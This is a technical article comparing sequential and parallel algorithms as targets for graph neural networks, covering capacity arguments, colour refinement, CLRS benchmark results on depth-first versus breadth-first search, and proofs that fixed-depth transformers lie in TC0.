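The first example is finding where a value x belongs in a sorted list. Binary search compares x with the middle item, discards half of the list, and repeats, which takes about 6 comparisons for 64 items. Each comparison depends on the one before, so a 64-node network needs 6 layers and has a capacity of 384.

The parallel method gives each item in the list its own processor. If the list is sorted from largest to smallest, each processor checks whether its item is at most x and, if so, tries to write the item's position into the same shared memory cell. When several processors write at once, this PRAM keeps the value from the lowest-numbered one, so the cell ends up holding the position of the first item that is at most x. The search takes a constant number of steps, however long the list is.

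This translates almost directly into a network. Node i computes ReLU(Aᵢ − x), where Aᵢ is its item, which is zero exactly when Aᵢ is at most x. The graph-level vector then picks out the lowest-numbered node with a zero. For the list 9, 7, 4, 2 and x = 5, the nodes compute 4, 2, 0 and 0, so x belongs at position 3. The nodes need no edges between them. The capacity is 64, a sixth of what binary search requires.

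For sorting, they compare bubble sort with odd-even transposition sort, which A. Nico Habermann proposed in 1972. Each processor in a line holds one item. In odd rounds, the processors at positions 1 and 2 compare their items and swap them if they are out of order, as do those at 3 and 4, and so on. In even rounds, the pairs are 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Starting from 4, 1, 3, 2, the first round gives 1, 4, 2, 3, the second gives 1, 2, 4, 3, and the third gives 1, 2, 3, 4. An item that has to travel the length of the line waits for at most one round and then moves one place per round, and n rounds are always enough to sort n items.

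On 64 items, both sorting methods make 2,016 comparisons. Bubble sort makes them one after another, while odd-even transposition sort makes 31 or 32 at once in each round. With constants dropped, as in the table, both come to n² = 4,096 operations.

| Algorithm (n = 64) | Operations | Layers | Capacity | Node efficiency | Edge efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 6 | 6 | 384 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |
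| Parallel search | 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Bubble sort | 4,096 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |
| Odd-even transposition sort | 4,096 | 64 | 4,096 | 1 | 1/64 |

The parallel sort has low edge efficiency because of how the network represents it. A line of 64 processors needs only 63 wires. But a network that swapped the items would have to reproduce their numerical values, which networks do poorly, so Engelmayer and colleagues have each node point to the item that precedes its own in the current order. Adjacent items in that order may be at any two nodes, so every node needs an edge to every other, and about 64 of the roughly 4,096 edges carry useful information in a given round. Sequential algorithms have the same problem to a greater degree, because an ordinary processor can read any two memory cells at any time.

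A node efficiency of 1 doesn't guarantee an efficient computation, because the measure compares the network with the algorithm it executes, and that algorithm may be wasteful. For n = 64, parallel search makes 64 comparisons where 6 would do, and odd-even transposition sort makes about n², or 4,096, where a good sequential method needs about n log n, or 384. The usual definition of parallel efficiency puts the work of the best sequential algorithm in the numerator, which gives both parallel methods an efficiency of 6/64, or about 9%. That is still better than the 1/64 of binary search on the same network, but node efficiency alone isn't enough to choose between algorithms.

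The third task, finding strongly connected components, does not fit the pattern. Kosaraju's sequential algorithm uses depth-first search and takes about n + m operations, so a graph with 64 nodes and 256 edges needs 320 layers and a capacity of 20,480. The parallel method picks a node and runs two breadth-first searches at once, one along the edges and one against them. The nodes that both searches reach form a component, and the method repeats from a node that has no component yet. In the worst case it needs 64 rounds of search with 64 layers each, for a capacity of 262,144. The worst case is rare because most searches end early, and the networks learned the parallel method more accurately than the sequential one.

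### Fewer nodes, more layers

A narrower network can search 64 items with less capacity, but it needs more depth. With 8 processors instead of 64, we first compare x with every eighth item to find the right block of eight, and then compare x with the items in that block. This takes 2 steps and 16 comparisons. A single processor takes 6 steps and 6 comparisons. So as the number of processors falls from 64 to 8 to 1, the depth rises from 1 to 2 to 6 and the capacity falls from 64 to 16 to 6.

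Sorting behaves similarly. Suppose 8 nodes hold 8 items each. Each node first sorts its own items, in about 8 × 3 = 24 steps. The nodes then follow the odd-even pattern with whole blocks. Two neighbours compare their sorted lists, and one keeps the smaller eight items while the other keeps the larger eight. Each exchange takes 8 steps, and 8 rounds are enough for 8 nodes, so the total is 24 + 64 = 88 steps. The network is one eighth as wide and only 24 layers deeper, and its capacity falls from 4,096 to 704. But each node's vector must hold at least eight items instead of one, so width in Loukas's sense increases, which offsets some of the reduction in capacity.

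A better algorithm can also reduce the depth while keeping all 64 nodes. A method that Kenneth Batcher published in 1968 sorts 64 items in 21 rounds, for a capacity of 1,344. Batcher's method takes about (log n)²/2 rounds, while odd-even transposition sort takes n. For a million items, Batcher's method needs 210 rounds instead of a million. Odd-even transposition sort is not a fast parallel algorithm by the standard of NC, but it suits a 64-node network because it is simple and has 1/64 the depth of bubble sort.

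### Threshold circuits

Researchers began treating neural networks as parallel machines in the 1980s. They modelled a neuron as a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value and 0 otherwise. This gate slightly generalises the majority gate of TC0. Parberry's *Neural Networks*, an annotated list of his papers, describes results he and Georg Schnitger obtained for parallel machines built from threshold gates. With polynomially many processors, these machines can compute parity and sort in constant time. They can also multiply two n-bit integers in O(log* n) time, where log* n is the number of times the logarithm must be taken before the result drops to 1 (4 for n = 65,536).

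Threshold gates make sorting this fast by speeding up the method that compares all pairs of items at once and then counts the results. A few layers of gates do the counting, as they do for parity, in place of a tree of additions. A few more layers move each item to its place. For 64 items, the first stage makes 2,016 comparisons and the second makes up to 4,096 threshold tests, one per item and possible count. The depth stays the same for a million items, but the number of gates grows to the order of 10^12.

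Multiplication is a little harder. The school method for two 64-bit numbers produces 64 shifted copies of one of them (some replaced by zero), which must then be added. Threshold gates can count the 1s in every column at once. Each count is at most 64, so it has at most 7 binary digits, and we can regroup the digits of all the counts into 7 numbers with the same sum as the original 64. A second round of counting reduces the 7 numbers to 3, and a third reduces the 3 to 2, which can be added using carry propagation, as in long addition. Each round reduces the number of summands to roughly its logarithm, so the number of rounds grows as log* n. In the early 1990s, Kai-Yeung Siu and colleagues designed threshold networks that multiply, divide and sort without repeated rounds, using a small, fixed number of layers.

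In the preface to his 1994 book on the subject, Parberry justified this line of work by noting that neural networks of the time worked on small problems but needed too many neurons or too much time on larger ones. He thought faster hardware would not solve this, because people would also want to solve larger problems, so what mattered was how quickly the requirements grew with the size of the input. To the objection that this analysis ignores learning, he replied that a network can't learn to compute a function if it lacks the neurons or time to compute it. The later survey *General-purpose computation with neural networks* (2003) sorts results by the type of network and also leaves learning aside. So the older theory, like the argument from capacity, gives necessary conditions for learning a function.

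Parallel hardware does not guarantee speed either. A Hopfield network is a set of units that keep updating in response to one another until nothing changes. Hung-Li Tseng and Parberry proved in 1996 that some planar Hopfield networks, whose connections can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing, take exponentially many steps to settle. However, a conventional computer can find a stable state of any planar Hopfield network in polynomial time.

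### Is a layer really one step?

All figures for node efficiency rest on the assumption that a node does one constant-time operation per layer. Engelmayer and colleagues point out that this is not quite right, because a network and an ordinary computer have different sets of constant-time operations, and neither set is strictly more powerful.

Breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, shows where a network is stronger. An ordinary algorithm looks at the edges one at a time and takes about n + m operations for n nodes and m edges. In a graph network, each node receives messages from all of its neighbours within a single layer. On a graph of 64 nodes with an edge from each to every other (4,032 one-way edges), the ordinary algorithm performs about 4,096 operations. The network reaches every node in one layer, with a capacity of 64, so its node efficiency is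 4,096/64 = 64. A share cannot be larger than 1, so the assumption has failed. Idle nodes also do little harm in this case, because a node that the search has already reached can repeat the same update without changing its answer, and the network doesn't need to learn a separate rule for waiting.

A neural network may need a whole subnetwork to do what an ordinary computer does in a single instruction, such as multiplying two numbers. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces, so it can only approximate a product, and greater accuracy requires more units or more layers. An ordinary computer also needs only one instruction to look up the memory cell whose address is stored in another cell, whereas a network has to learn to compare that address with every node's position.

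These differences undermine precise comparisons, such as a sixfold advantage for parallel search. They matter much less for comparisons with complexity classes, which ignore constant factors and even powers of log n. Suppose a network has polynomially many nodes, applies a fixed rule in each layer and rounds its numbers to polynomially many bits. Each layer then consists of weighted sums and simple functions, which constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. A threshold circuit with depth proportional to d can therefore simulate a network with d layers, as can an ordinary circuit with depth proportional to d·log n. If d is polynomial in log n, the problem the network solves is in NC.

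If a network of this kind solved a P-complete problem in so few layers, all of P would be in NC. This holds whether a layer counts as one operation or as sixty-four. Parberry and Schnitger had proved a similar result for clocked Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network whose units switch on and off at random. A threshold circuit can simulate such a machine with only a constant factor more time and polynomially more gates.

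The argument depends on the limit on precision. If a node could store numbers with unlimited digits and process them exactly, one vector could encode the whole input and one update could do any amount of computation. The argument also gives only a lower bound on depth. A problem in NC has a shallow circuit of polynomial size, but that size may be n² or n³, and a graph network with one node per item has only n processors. Engelmayer and colleagues therefore use the classes as a guide to which tasks may be hard for networks, and do not claim that every problem in NC is easy.

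### Colour refinement

Message passing is the standard algorithm for one P-complete problem. This algorithm, called colour refinement or the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, tells the nodes of a graph apart. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, two nodes of the same colour get different new colours if some colour occurs a different number of times among their neighbours. The algorithm stops when a round separates no more nodes. To compare two graphs, we run it on both together and check whether every colour occurs equally often in each.

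A layer of a graph network does the same thing with vectors in place of colours. A node's new vector depends only on its old vector and the collection of its neighbours' vectors, so if all nodes start out alike, two nodes with the same colour after r rounds must have the same vector after r layers. For example, every node has two neighbours in both a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles, so all nodes always share one colour and no message-passing network can tell the two graphs apart. More width or depth does not help, but networks with sufficiently flexible layers can approximate any continuous function that respects these limits (Peyré, 2026, *Universality and invariance*).

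Networks can therefore match colour refinement, and they need one layer per round. On a line of 64 nodes, the first round separates the two end nodes, which have one neighbour each, from the rest. The second round separates the nodes next to them, and this continues towards the middle until the colouring is complete after 31 rounds. Every useful round adds at least one colour, so a graph with n nodes needs at most n − 1 rounds. *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement* (2025) studies the graphs that need all n − 1, and notes that a PRAM with O(n) processors takes time proportional to the number of rounds.

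A single round needs little circuit depth. Grohe and Verbitsky proved in 2006 that a TC0 circuit can carry out one round, and *On the Parallel Complexity of Identifying Groups and Quasigroups via Decompositions* (2025) uses this result to analyse related algorithms. A real network may need more resources for a round. In a 64-node graph, a node may have 63 neighbours, each with one of 64 colours, which allows about 6 × 10^36 different collections. At most 64 of these can occur in any one graph, but a network whose arithmetic is fixed before it receives the graph has to distinguish them all, which takes numbers of more than 120 bits. In *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024) study the resources a single round requires when messages and precision are limited, and separate networks of this input-independent kind from those whose parameters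 may depend on the graph.

On the line of 64 nodes, a cleverer method could skip most of the rounds. A node's final colour depends only on its distance from the nearer end, and processors can find that distance in about six rounds by jumping 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps along the line. But Martin Grohe proved in the 1990s that deciding whether colour refinement distinguishes two given graphs is P-complete, so no such shortcut works for all graphs unless NC equals P.

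This is because colours can carry signals through a circuit. For simplicity, we assume that edges are one-way, so a node takes in only the colours of nodes that point to it, and that the circuit has no NOT gates. The circuit value problem is still P-complete without them. We represent each gate by two nodes, a and b, and give both a starting colour that no other gate has. The gate's signal is 1 if refinement eventually gives a and b different colours, and 0 if they stay the same. For an input of 1, we instead give a and b different starting colours.

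For an OR gate, we draw edges from the a nodes of its two inputs to its own a node, and from their b nodes to its own b node. Once the a and b nodes of either input differ in colour, the gate's a and b nodes receive different collections of colours, so they get different colours too.

An AND gate needs four nodes between its two input pairs and its own pair, a and b. Each of the four receives edges from one node of each input pair, giving the combinations a with a, b with b, a with b, and b with a. The first two combinations feed the gate's node a, and the last two feed its node b. If both input pairs differ in colour, all four combinations are different, so the gate's a and b get different colours. If only the first pair differs, "a with a" has the same colour as "a with b", and "b with b" has the same colour as "b with a". The gate's a and b then receive the same collection of colours,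 so they keep the same colour.

Refinement on this graph evaluates the circuit, and the colours of the last pair give its output. With two-way edges, signals could also leak backwards from a gate to its inputs, so Grohe's proof adds a construction that lets them pass only forwards. A circuit with a thousand levels of AND gates takes about two thousand rounds in this scheme, and a message-passing network that follows the colours needs as many layers. A network with a fixed number of layers, say eight, completes only eight rounds, and by Grohe and Verbitsky's result eight rounds are still a TC0 computation.

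Stronger versions of the algorithm colour pairs of nodes, or larger groups, and some graph networks imitate them. The version for pairs can distinguish the six-node ring from the two triangles, but it has to keep n² colours, or 4,096 for 64 nodes. *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds* (Döring and Neuen, 2026) proves that the version for pairs stops within 5(n − 1) rounds, or 315 for 64 nodes. The previous bound was of order n log n. Martin Fürer had already found graphs on which the number of rounds grows in proportion to n.

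Grohe's theorem also covers these versions, for every fixed group size. The October results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* include a paper on the computational complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement. For a fixed group size, new algorithms may still reduce the work or the number of rounds on particular kinds of graph.

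## Do networks learn parallel algorithms better than sequential ones?

The capacity argument gives a minimum size for a network that executes an algorithm, but it doesn't show whether training will find the right weights. Only experiments can settle that, and most of those on graph networks use the CLRS benchmark, a collection of tasks.

### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, including searching, sorting, shortest paths, string matching and depth-first search. The selection started from 94 candidates and excluded, among others, every task whose answer is a number, because a fair score would depend on how a network represents numbers. This removed linear programming and maximum flow, two of the best-known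 P-complete problems, for a reason unrelated to parallelism.

Every input becomes a graph. In sorting, for example, each list item is a node. The network applies the same layer repeatedly, with the same weights each time. During training it must predict the algorithm's answer and its intermediate states, which are called hints. When insertion sort runs on 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the list becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. As in the network version of odd-even sort, each node points to the item just before it, and the hints record how these pointers change.

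Textbook insertion sort compares a new item with its neighbours one by one until it finds the right place. A layer can make all those comparisons at once, so the CLRS benchmark records each insertion as a single step. It shortens other algorithms in the same way wherever the order of operations doesn't matter. As a result, many of its "sequential" algorithms are already partly parallel.

At test time the network works from its own earlier predictions and runs for as many steps as the real algorithm has hints, so its depth grows with the input. The original training inputs had 16 nodes (later versions mix sizes from 4 to 16) and the test inputs have 64, so the benchmark measures length generalisation, or correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. For most tasks the score, micro-F1, amounts to the percentage of output values that are right. For a search tree, it is the share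 of nodes with the correct parent.

Veličković and colleagues tested five kinds of network. The best scored 99.9% on breadth-first search, but none scored above 13.4% on depth-first search. They observed that networks tended to do best on tasks with few steps, such as breadth-first search and the Bellman-Ford method for shortest paths, and struggled with long or recursive computations.

That result seems to fit the complexity classes, but results on other tasks do not. All five networks scored below 5% on string matching and on quickselect, which finds the item of a given rank in an unsorted list. A random guess among 64 positions would score about 1.6%. Both problems are well inside NC, because a parallel machine can test every possible match position at once and can find an item's rank by comparing all pairs and counting.

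### Two algorithms for the same task

Engelmayer and colleagues used the benchmark to compare a sequential and a parallel algorithm on each of three tasks: searching, sorting and finding strongly connected components. They trained four kinds of network on inputs of size 4, 7, 11, 13 and 16 for 2,000 iterations, tested them on size 64, and repeated every run with three random seeds. In Deep Sets, nodes exchange no messages along edges. In a graph attention network (GAT), each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' messages, while in a message-passing network (MPNN), each node takes the largest value of each entry across those messages. A pointer graph network (PGN) works like an MPNN but uses only the edges that the input or the hints mark as important.

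| Network | Binary search | Parallel search | Bubble sort | Odd-even sort | Components, sequential | Components, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 67.2% | 100% | 57.5% | 77.8% | 26.2% | 41.1% |
| GAT | 3.4% | 100% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 28.9% | 76.6% |
| MPNN | 79.8% | 100% | 34.5% | 52.4% | 34.0% | 75.0% |
| PGN | 77.2% | 100% | 50.9% | 62.0% | 35.1% | 82.3% |

The parallel algorithm has the higher average in all twelve comparisons. Networks also train faster on it, since each example takes fewer steps. Binary search and the sequential components algorithm took more than twice as long to train as their parallel counterparts, and bubble sort took more than four times as long.

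The evidence is weakest for sorting. The PGN's scores varied between seeds by about 18 points for bubble sort and 26 for odd-even sort, so an 11-point difference means little with three seeds. Only Deep Sets has a sorting gap clearly larger than its spread. It also has the best sorting scores even though its nodes don't exchange messages, which doesn't fit well with an explanation based on how well the messages match the algorithm.

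Engelmayer and colleagues also shrank each node's vector from 128 numbers to 8. Parallel search stayed at 98% or above. For components, the parallel algorithm's lead in the three message-passing networks fell from more than 40 points to about 15. For sorting with the MPNN, the sequential algorithm scored higher than the parallel one, 40.8% to 30.6%.

All three tasks are in NC, so the experiment compares algorithms, not complexity classes. Searching a list is not inherently sequential, yet the GAT scored 3.4% when it had to imitate binary search. Kosaraju's algorithm, the sequential method for finding strongly connected components, solves a problem in NC using depth-first search in a fixed order, which is P-complete. Its hints therefore train the network to follow a harder computation than the answer requires.

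The components task also counts against the capacity argument. In the worst case the parallel algorithm needs more capacity than Kosaraju's, yet it scored up to 48 points higher. That worst case is rare, and the parallel algorithm spends its time on breadth-first search, where idle nodes do little harm. Engelmayer and colleagues conclude that node efficiency (the share of node updates that do useful work) is only loosely related to accuracy. They think low efficiency can hurt accuracy but high efficiency does not ensure it.

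### The NC-learnability hypothesis

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) made a stronger claim, the NC-learnability hypothesis, which holds that training by gradient descent works best for algorithms in NC. They describe it as preliminary and as one of several causes of failure. Their main test compares breadth-first with depth-first search because the two programs are so alike. Both explore a graph from a starting node and return each node's parent, but breadth-first search is in NC, while depth-first search with a fixed order of neighbours is P-complete. CLRS fixes the order by breaking ties in favour of the node with the lower position.

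Graph attention networks averaged 94.8% on breadth-first search and 11.8% on depth-first search, where the best run reached 21%. Each setting had a budget of at least 128 samples, so that a few unlucky runs could not determine the result.

The two tasks differ in other ways, and Saldyt and Kambhampati tried to remove these differences one at a time. Depth-first search has longer hints (which they call traces), so they rewrote the breadth-first hints to add one neighbour per step instead of a whole layer. Depth-first hints are also more complicated, with a stack, visiting times and the current edge, so they kept only what breadth-first hints contain, which is each node's parent and whether the search has visited it. Finally, they trained without any hints.

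| Training | Breadth-first search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hints | 94.8% | 11.8% |
| Hints stretched to one neighbour per step | 92.9% | not applicable |
| Hints cut to parent and visited | not applicable | 11.7% |
| No hints | 98.7% | 16.5% |

Neither the length nor the complexity of the hints explains the gap. Hints even seem to hurt performance slightly. However, the improvement from 94.8% to 98.7% without them may be partly an artefact, because the 94.8% average includes runs with somewhat different training settings.

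The hypothesis is ambiguous because NC is a class of problems, not algorithms. If it means that networks learn best when the *problem* is in NC, their poor results on Kosaraju's algorithm, binary search and string matching count against it. If it means that networks learn best when the *algorithm* they imitate takes few parallel steps, the results for Kosaraju's algorithm and string matching fit, but binary search still doesn't, since it takes only about six steps on 64 items. On this second reading, the P-completeness of depth-first search would also be irrelevant, because any long chain of steps would explain poor results equally well. Breadth-first search can take many parallel steps too. On a long line of nodes, message passing needs about one round per node, and only the method of combining reachability tables puts the problem in NC.

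### What the controls leave in place

Unlike a line, the benchmark's graphs have very short paths between nodes. The 64-node test graphs are random, and each possible edge is present with probability one half (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024, *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*). A node with no edge to the starting node is still two edges away unless none of the other 62 nodes links them, which has a probability of (3/4)^62, or about 2 in 100 million. Two rounds of message passing are therefore practically always enough for breadth-first search. The stretched hints made the trace longer but not the computation, so a network that ignores them can still finish in two layers.

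Depth-first search on the same graphs is a long chain of choices, each dependent on which nodes the earlier ones used up. When ten nodes remain unvisited, the chance that the current node has no edge to any of them is 1 in 1,024, so in a 64-node graph the search almost always visits more than fifty nodes before its first dead end. In a 16-node graph the chain has at most 15 links. Moving from 16 to 64 nodes makes the depth-first chain about four times longer but barely changes breadth-first search, so the same test requires far more generalisation for depth-first search.

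On graphs of the sizes used in training, the network scores about 99% on both depth-first and breadth-first search. It can therefore learn depth-first search, at least at small sizes, but it fails to extend it to larger graphs. Accumulated errors alone do not explain the drop to 12% at 64 nodes. Even if one mistake spoils everything after it, a score of 99% on 16 nodes implies so few mistakes per step that the same rate would leave the score at 64 nodes above 80%. The learned rule itself must therefore get worse on larger graphs.

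P-completeness doesn't rule out success here either. Even if NC and P differ, it excludes only polynomial-size networks whose number of layers is polynomial in log n. A CLRS network uses many more layers than that on depth-first search, because it runs one step for every hint and so gets as much sequential time as the algorithm it copies. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) stays closer to what the theory supports. It calls a problem serial if it needs more depth or more steps as its size grows, and argues that depth and width should be counted separately, because replacing depth with width can require networks of exponential size. This claim is about how much computation a network needs, and a network with enough steps could still fail to learn.

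Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also report results on sparser graphs, where breadth-first search takes more rounds, and the gap between breadth-first and depth-first search remains. They trained an ordinary pointer graph network on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested it on larger ones. At 80 nodes, it found the right parent for 99.8% of nodes in breadth-first search and 38.4% in depth-first search. At 1,600 nodes, the figures were 98.5% and 23.1%. However, it got no 1,600-node graph entirely right on either task, so even for breadth-first search it had learned a good approximation and not the algorithm.

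*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related failure in a network that reproduces every hint correctly in training but, on graphs outside its training range, marks nodes as reached before the search gets to them. Graph reachability is in NC, so having a short parallel algorithm does not by itself ensure length generalisation.

### Networks that learn depth-first search

Ordinary programs for depth-first search use a stack, a list from which they always remove the newest entry first, to backtrack from dead ends. Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023), in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, added a stack to a graph network. At each step the network predicts whether to push its current state onto the stack, pop the top one off, or do nothing, and hints teach it when to do each. They also replaced the CLRS hints, which give every node's parent at every step, with hints that describe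 little more than the current node, so the network has to use its memory to backtrack. Finally, they recorded each parent when the search found it, instead of asking the network for all of them at the end.

The networks were trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes and tested on graphs of 96 nodes. A strong earlier network scored 99.8% at 32 nodes and 53.9% at 96, with a spread of 14 points between runs. The network with a stack for every node scored 100% at both sizes in all three runs.

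Only part of this improvement came from the stack. Much of it came from describing the algorithm to the network in a form that matches its steps. With the new hints and no stack, the network scored 72.9% at 96 nodes, though only 65.3% at 32. One stack shared by the whole graph gave 73.0% at 96. The shared-stack version fell to 25.1% when the researchers went back to reading all the parents at the end, and to 43.9% when they stopped feeding it some of the correct hints during training.

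Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to keep the rule from getting worse on larger graphs. In an ordinary network a node's vector can take any value, so small errors can push it to values that never occurred in training. Attention also spreads over more neighbours as the graph grows, which weakens the message from the one that matters. Their network forces each node and edge into one of a small fixed set of states after every step, and each node takes a message from exactly one neighbour. The network keeps numbers such as edge lengths separate from these states and uses them only to break ties between equally important neighbours.

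After training on at most 16 nodes, the network restricted to fixed states scored 100% on depth-first search at every size up to 1,600, and it did the same on the other five tasks. Because the states are few, it was also possible to check that the network makes the correct transition for every possible combination of states and message, which guarantees correct results on graphs of any size. Without the restriction to fixed states, the network did no better than the ordinary ones.

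The 12% score for depth-first search comes from the graph attention network in the original benchmark and does not describe graph networks in general. Other networks had already scored far higher on the standard 64-node test by the time Saldyt and Kambhampati wrote. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova list 47.8% for Triplet-GMPNN, a 2022 network that also passes messages between triples of nodes; 74.3% for G-ForgetNet, which limits what a network carries from one step to the next; and 100% for Hint-ReLIC, which uses the hints differently during training.

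| Network | Test size | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks in the original benchmark | 64 | 7–13% |
| Triplet-GMPNN | 64 | 47.8% |
| G-ForgetNet | 64 | 74.3% |
| Hint-ReLIC | 64 | 100% |
| Stack for every node (Jürß and colleagues) | 96 | 100% |
| Discrete states (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova) | 1,600 | 100% |

Depth-first search was still an outlier in November 2026. *Attention at Absolute Zero* trained a single network on all thirty CLRS tasks, and the network averaged 97.2% on the 64-node test. For 29 of the tasks, the answer came after eight rounds of the same block. Depth-first search needed n rounds (64 on this test), and the network still scored only 79.6% on it. Networks trained on a single task scored 73.0% on depth-first search in the paper's general setting and 100% in a variant it calls "cold". FloydNet, a rival system, scores 100% on depth-first search with hints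 and 75.1% without, but 100% on breadth-first search either way.

One task needs depth proportional to n, while searching, sorting and shortest paths finish in eight rounds, as the complexity classes would lead us to expect. This difference in depth is better evidence for the classes as a guide than the gap in accuracy, because it concerns the number of steps rather than the success of training. But the test used only one size, 64 nodes, and eight rounds may not be enough at 6,400.

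### What a network can represent and what training finds

The gap between what a network can compute and what training finds also exists for parallel problems. To measure it, Saldyt and Kambhampati used what they call neural compilation, in which a programmer works out the weights that make a network execute a given algorithm and sets them directly, without training.

The compiled Bellman-Ford network has about 500 weights. Each node's vector holds four numbers: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, its parent, and its own label. In every layer, a node takes the neighbours already reached, adds the length of the connecting edge to each one's distance, and uses attention to pick the smallest total. The compiled network is exact. Training networks of the same size from 1,024 random starting points gave a best result of 88.8% for Bellman-Ford, even after a design change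 that makes the algorithm easier to express, and 99.6% for breadth-first search.

Training can also degrade a correct solution. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train the compiled networks, accuracy fell to a little over 80% on average, with large differences between runs. The full-size networks that scored well didn't follow the textbook algorithms. Their predictions of the hints were accurate for the first few steps and then drifted, even for breadth-first search.

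Both algorithms in these experiments solve problems in NC, so membership in NC doesn't close the gap. Saldyt and Kambhampati did not compile depth-first search, so their results leave open whether the graph attention network could represent a rule for it that works at every size or lacks the memory to do so. The networks with stacks and discrete states do represent such a rule, but they have different designs.

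Sorting provides some of the best evidence for the spirit of the hypothesis. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network to imitate insertion sort on lists of 16 items and read out its answer after each step. The answer was in sorted order for 13 of 64 test lists after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 after step 10, whereas insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The network's predictions of the hints stayed poor throughout. Although it was trained on a sequential method for a parallelisable problem, it found a shorter way to the answer on most lists. Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that an early answer does not identify the method the network uses.

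They then built a network that does follow insertion sort. It connects the items in a line, gives each node one of six roles (such as "the item being inserted"), and receives the result of each comparison between neighbours as an input, so it doesn't have to learn to compare numbers. After training on lists of 16 items, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items correctly. The network had the information it needed to detect when an insertion was complete, but it did not learn to use that information until the researchers trained a separate part of the network to output whether the insertion was complete. Without this extra training, it sorted no list correctly, even at length 16.

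Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against a strict reading of the hypothesis. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, they prove that training on a small set of examples can, with high probability, produce networks that execute breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and depth-first search exactly. The result requires that every node has a limited number of neighbours and that numbers have finite precision. They first train a group of small networks on the instructions a single node follows, then place them inside a graph network that runs the whole algorithm.

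Training never involves the long chain of choices in depth-first search, because each instruction is a short local rule. The same is true of the discrete networks, which received the correct state at every step of training. In all these cases a person has already broken the sequential algorithm into steps, and the network only has to learn one step at a time. Without those steps, even a parallel algorithm is hard to learn. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their discrete network on breadth-first search without hints, but it never reached a perfect score on the validation graphs. With k states available, the network tended to label nodes by their distance from the start, up to distance k, and made errors beyond that.

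## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

A graph network on the CLRS benchmark gets more layers when the algorithm it copies has more steps. A transformer that answers in a single pass has the same number of layers for every input, although a longer input gives it more positions. Under mild assumptions, this limits it to problems in TC0, which are those solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. TC0 is a much smaller class than NC.

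### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by translating the network into a circuit one layer at a time. They assume that the vector at each position has at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. A position can then store its own index and references to a few other positions, but not the whole input.

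Most of the proof relies on lookup tables. A function that reads c·log n bits has only 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible inputs. A circuit can compute it with one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 when the actual input matches, and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates of all the inputs for which that bit is 1. Including a first level of NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size for any such function.

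The circuit for one transformer layer has five stages:

1. For every pair of positions i and j, a table gives the relevance of j to i, which depends only on their two vectors.
2. For every i, an adder sums the n relevance scores.
3. For every pair, a table multiplies j's vector by its score and divides the result by the sum from stage 2.
4. For every i, an adder sums the n results, which gives the weighted average that attention needs.
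5. At every position, a table does the small calculation that follows attention.

The circuit processes all pairs and positions within a stage in parallel, so the input length affects its size but not its depth. With 1,024 tokens and 10-bit vectors, the table in stage 1 has about a million rows, and the circuit needs about a million copies of it. Such a circuit is too large to be practical, but its size is polynomial in n.

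A lookup table for the sums would need exponentially many rows, because n scores together have n·c·log n bits. The proof therefore needs majority gates for this step. They count the 1s in each binary column, as in the threshold circuits for multiplication, and a fixed number of levels finishes the sum. If an adder has depth a, a layer has depth 9 + 2a. A transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)·d, where the first three levels turn tokens into vectors. With a = 6 and 32 layers, the depth is 675, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

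These circuits meet the uniformity condition because a program with little memory can print them; it only has to count through positions and table rows. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves that each component of a transformer can be computed by circuits that meet a stricter form of this condition.

### Precision, depth and size

The lookup tables depend on the limit of c·log n bits, but *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the result also holds for numbers with polynomially many bits. A table for such numbers would be far too large, so the proof uses circuits for the arithmetic itself. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide these numbers, and can even multiply n of them together.

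That last operation also gives the exponential function, which attention uses to turn scores into weights. To find e^x, the circuit writes x as k·ln 2 + r, with r between 0 and ln 2, so that e^x = 2^k·e^r. It then finds e^r by computing the powers of r in parallel and adding the terms of the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …, leaving out those too small to matter. So a transformer that calculates with a million digits is still in TC0. Early proofs that transformers can run any program assumed unlimited precision.

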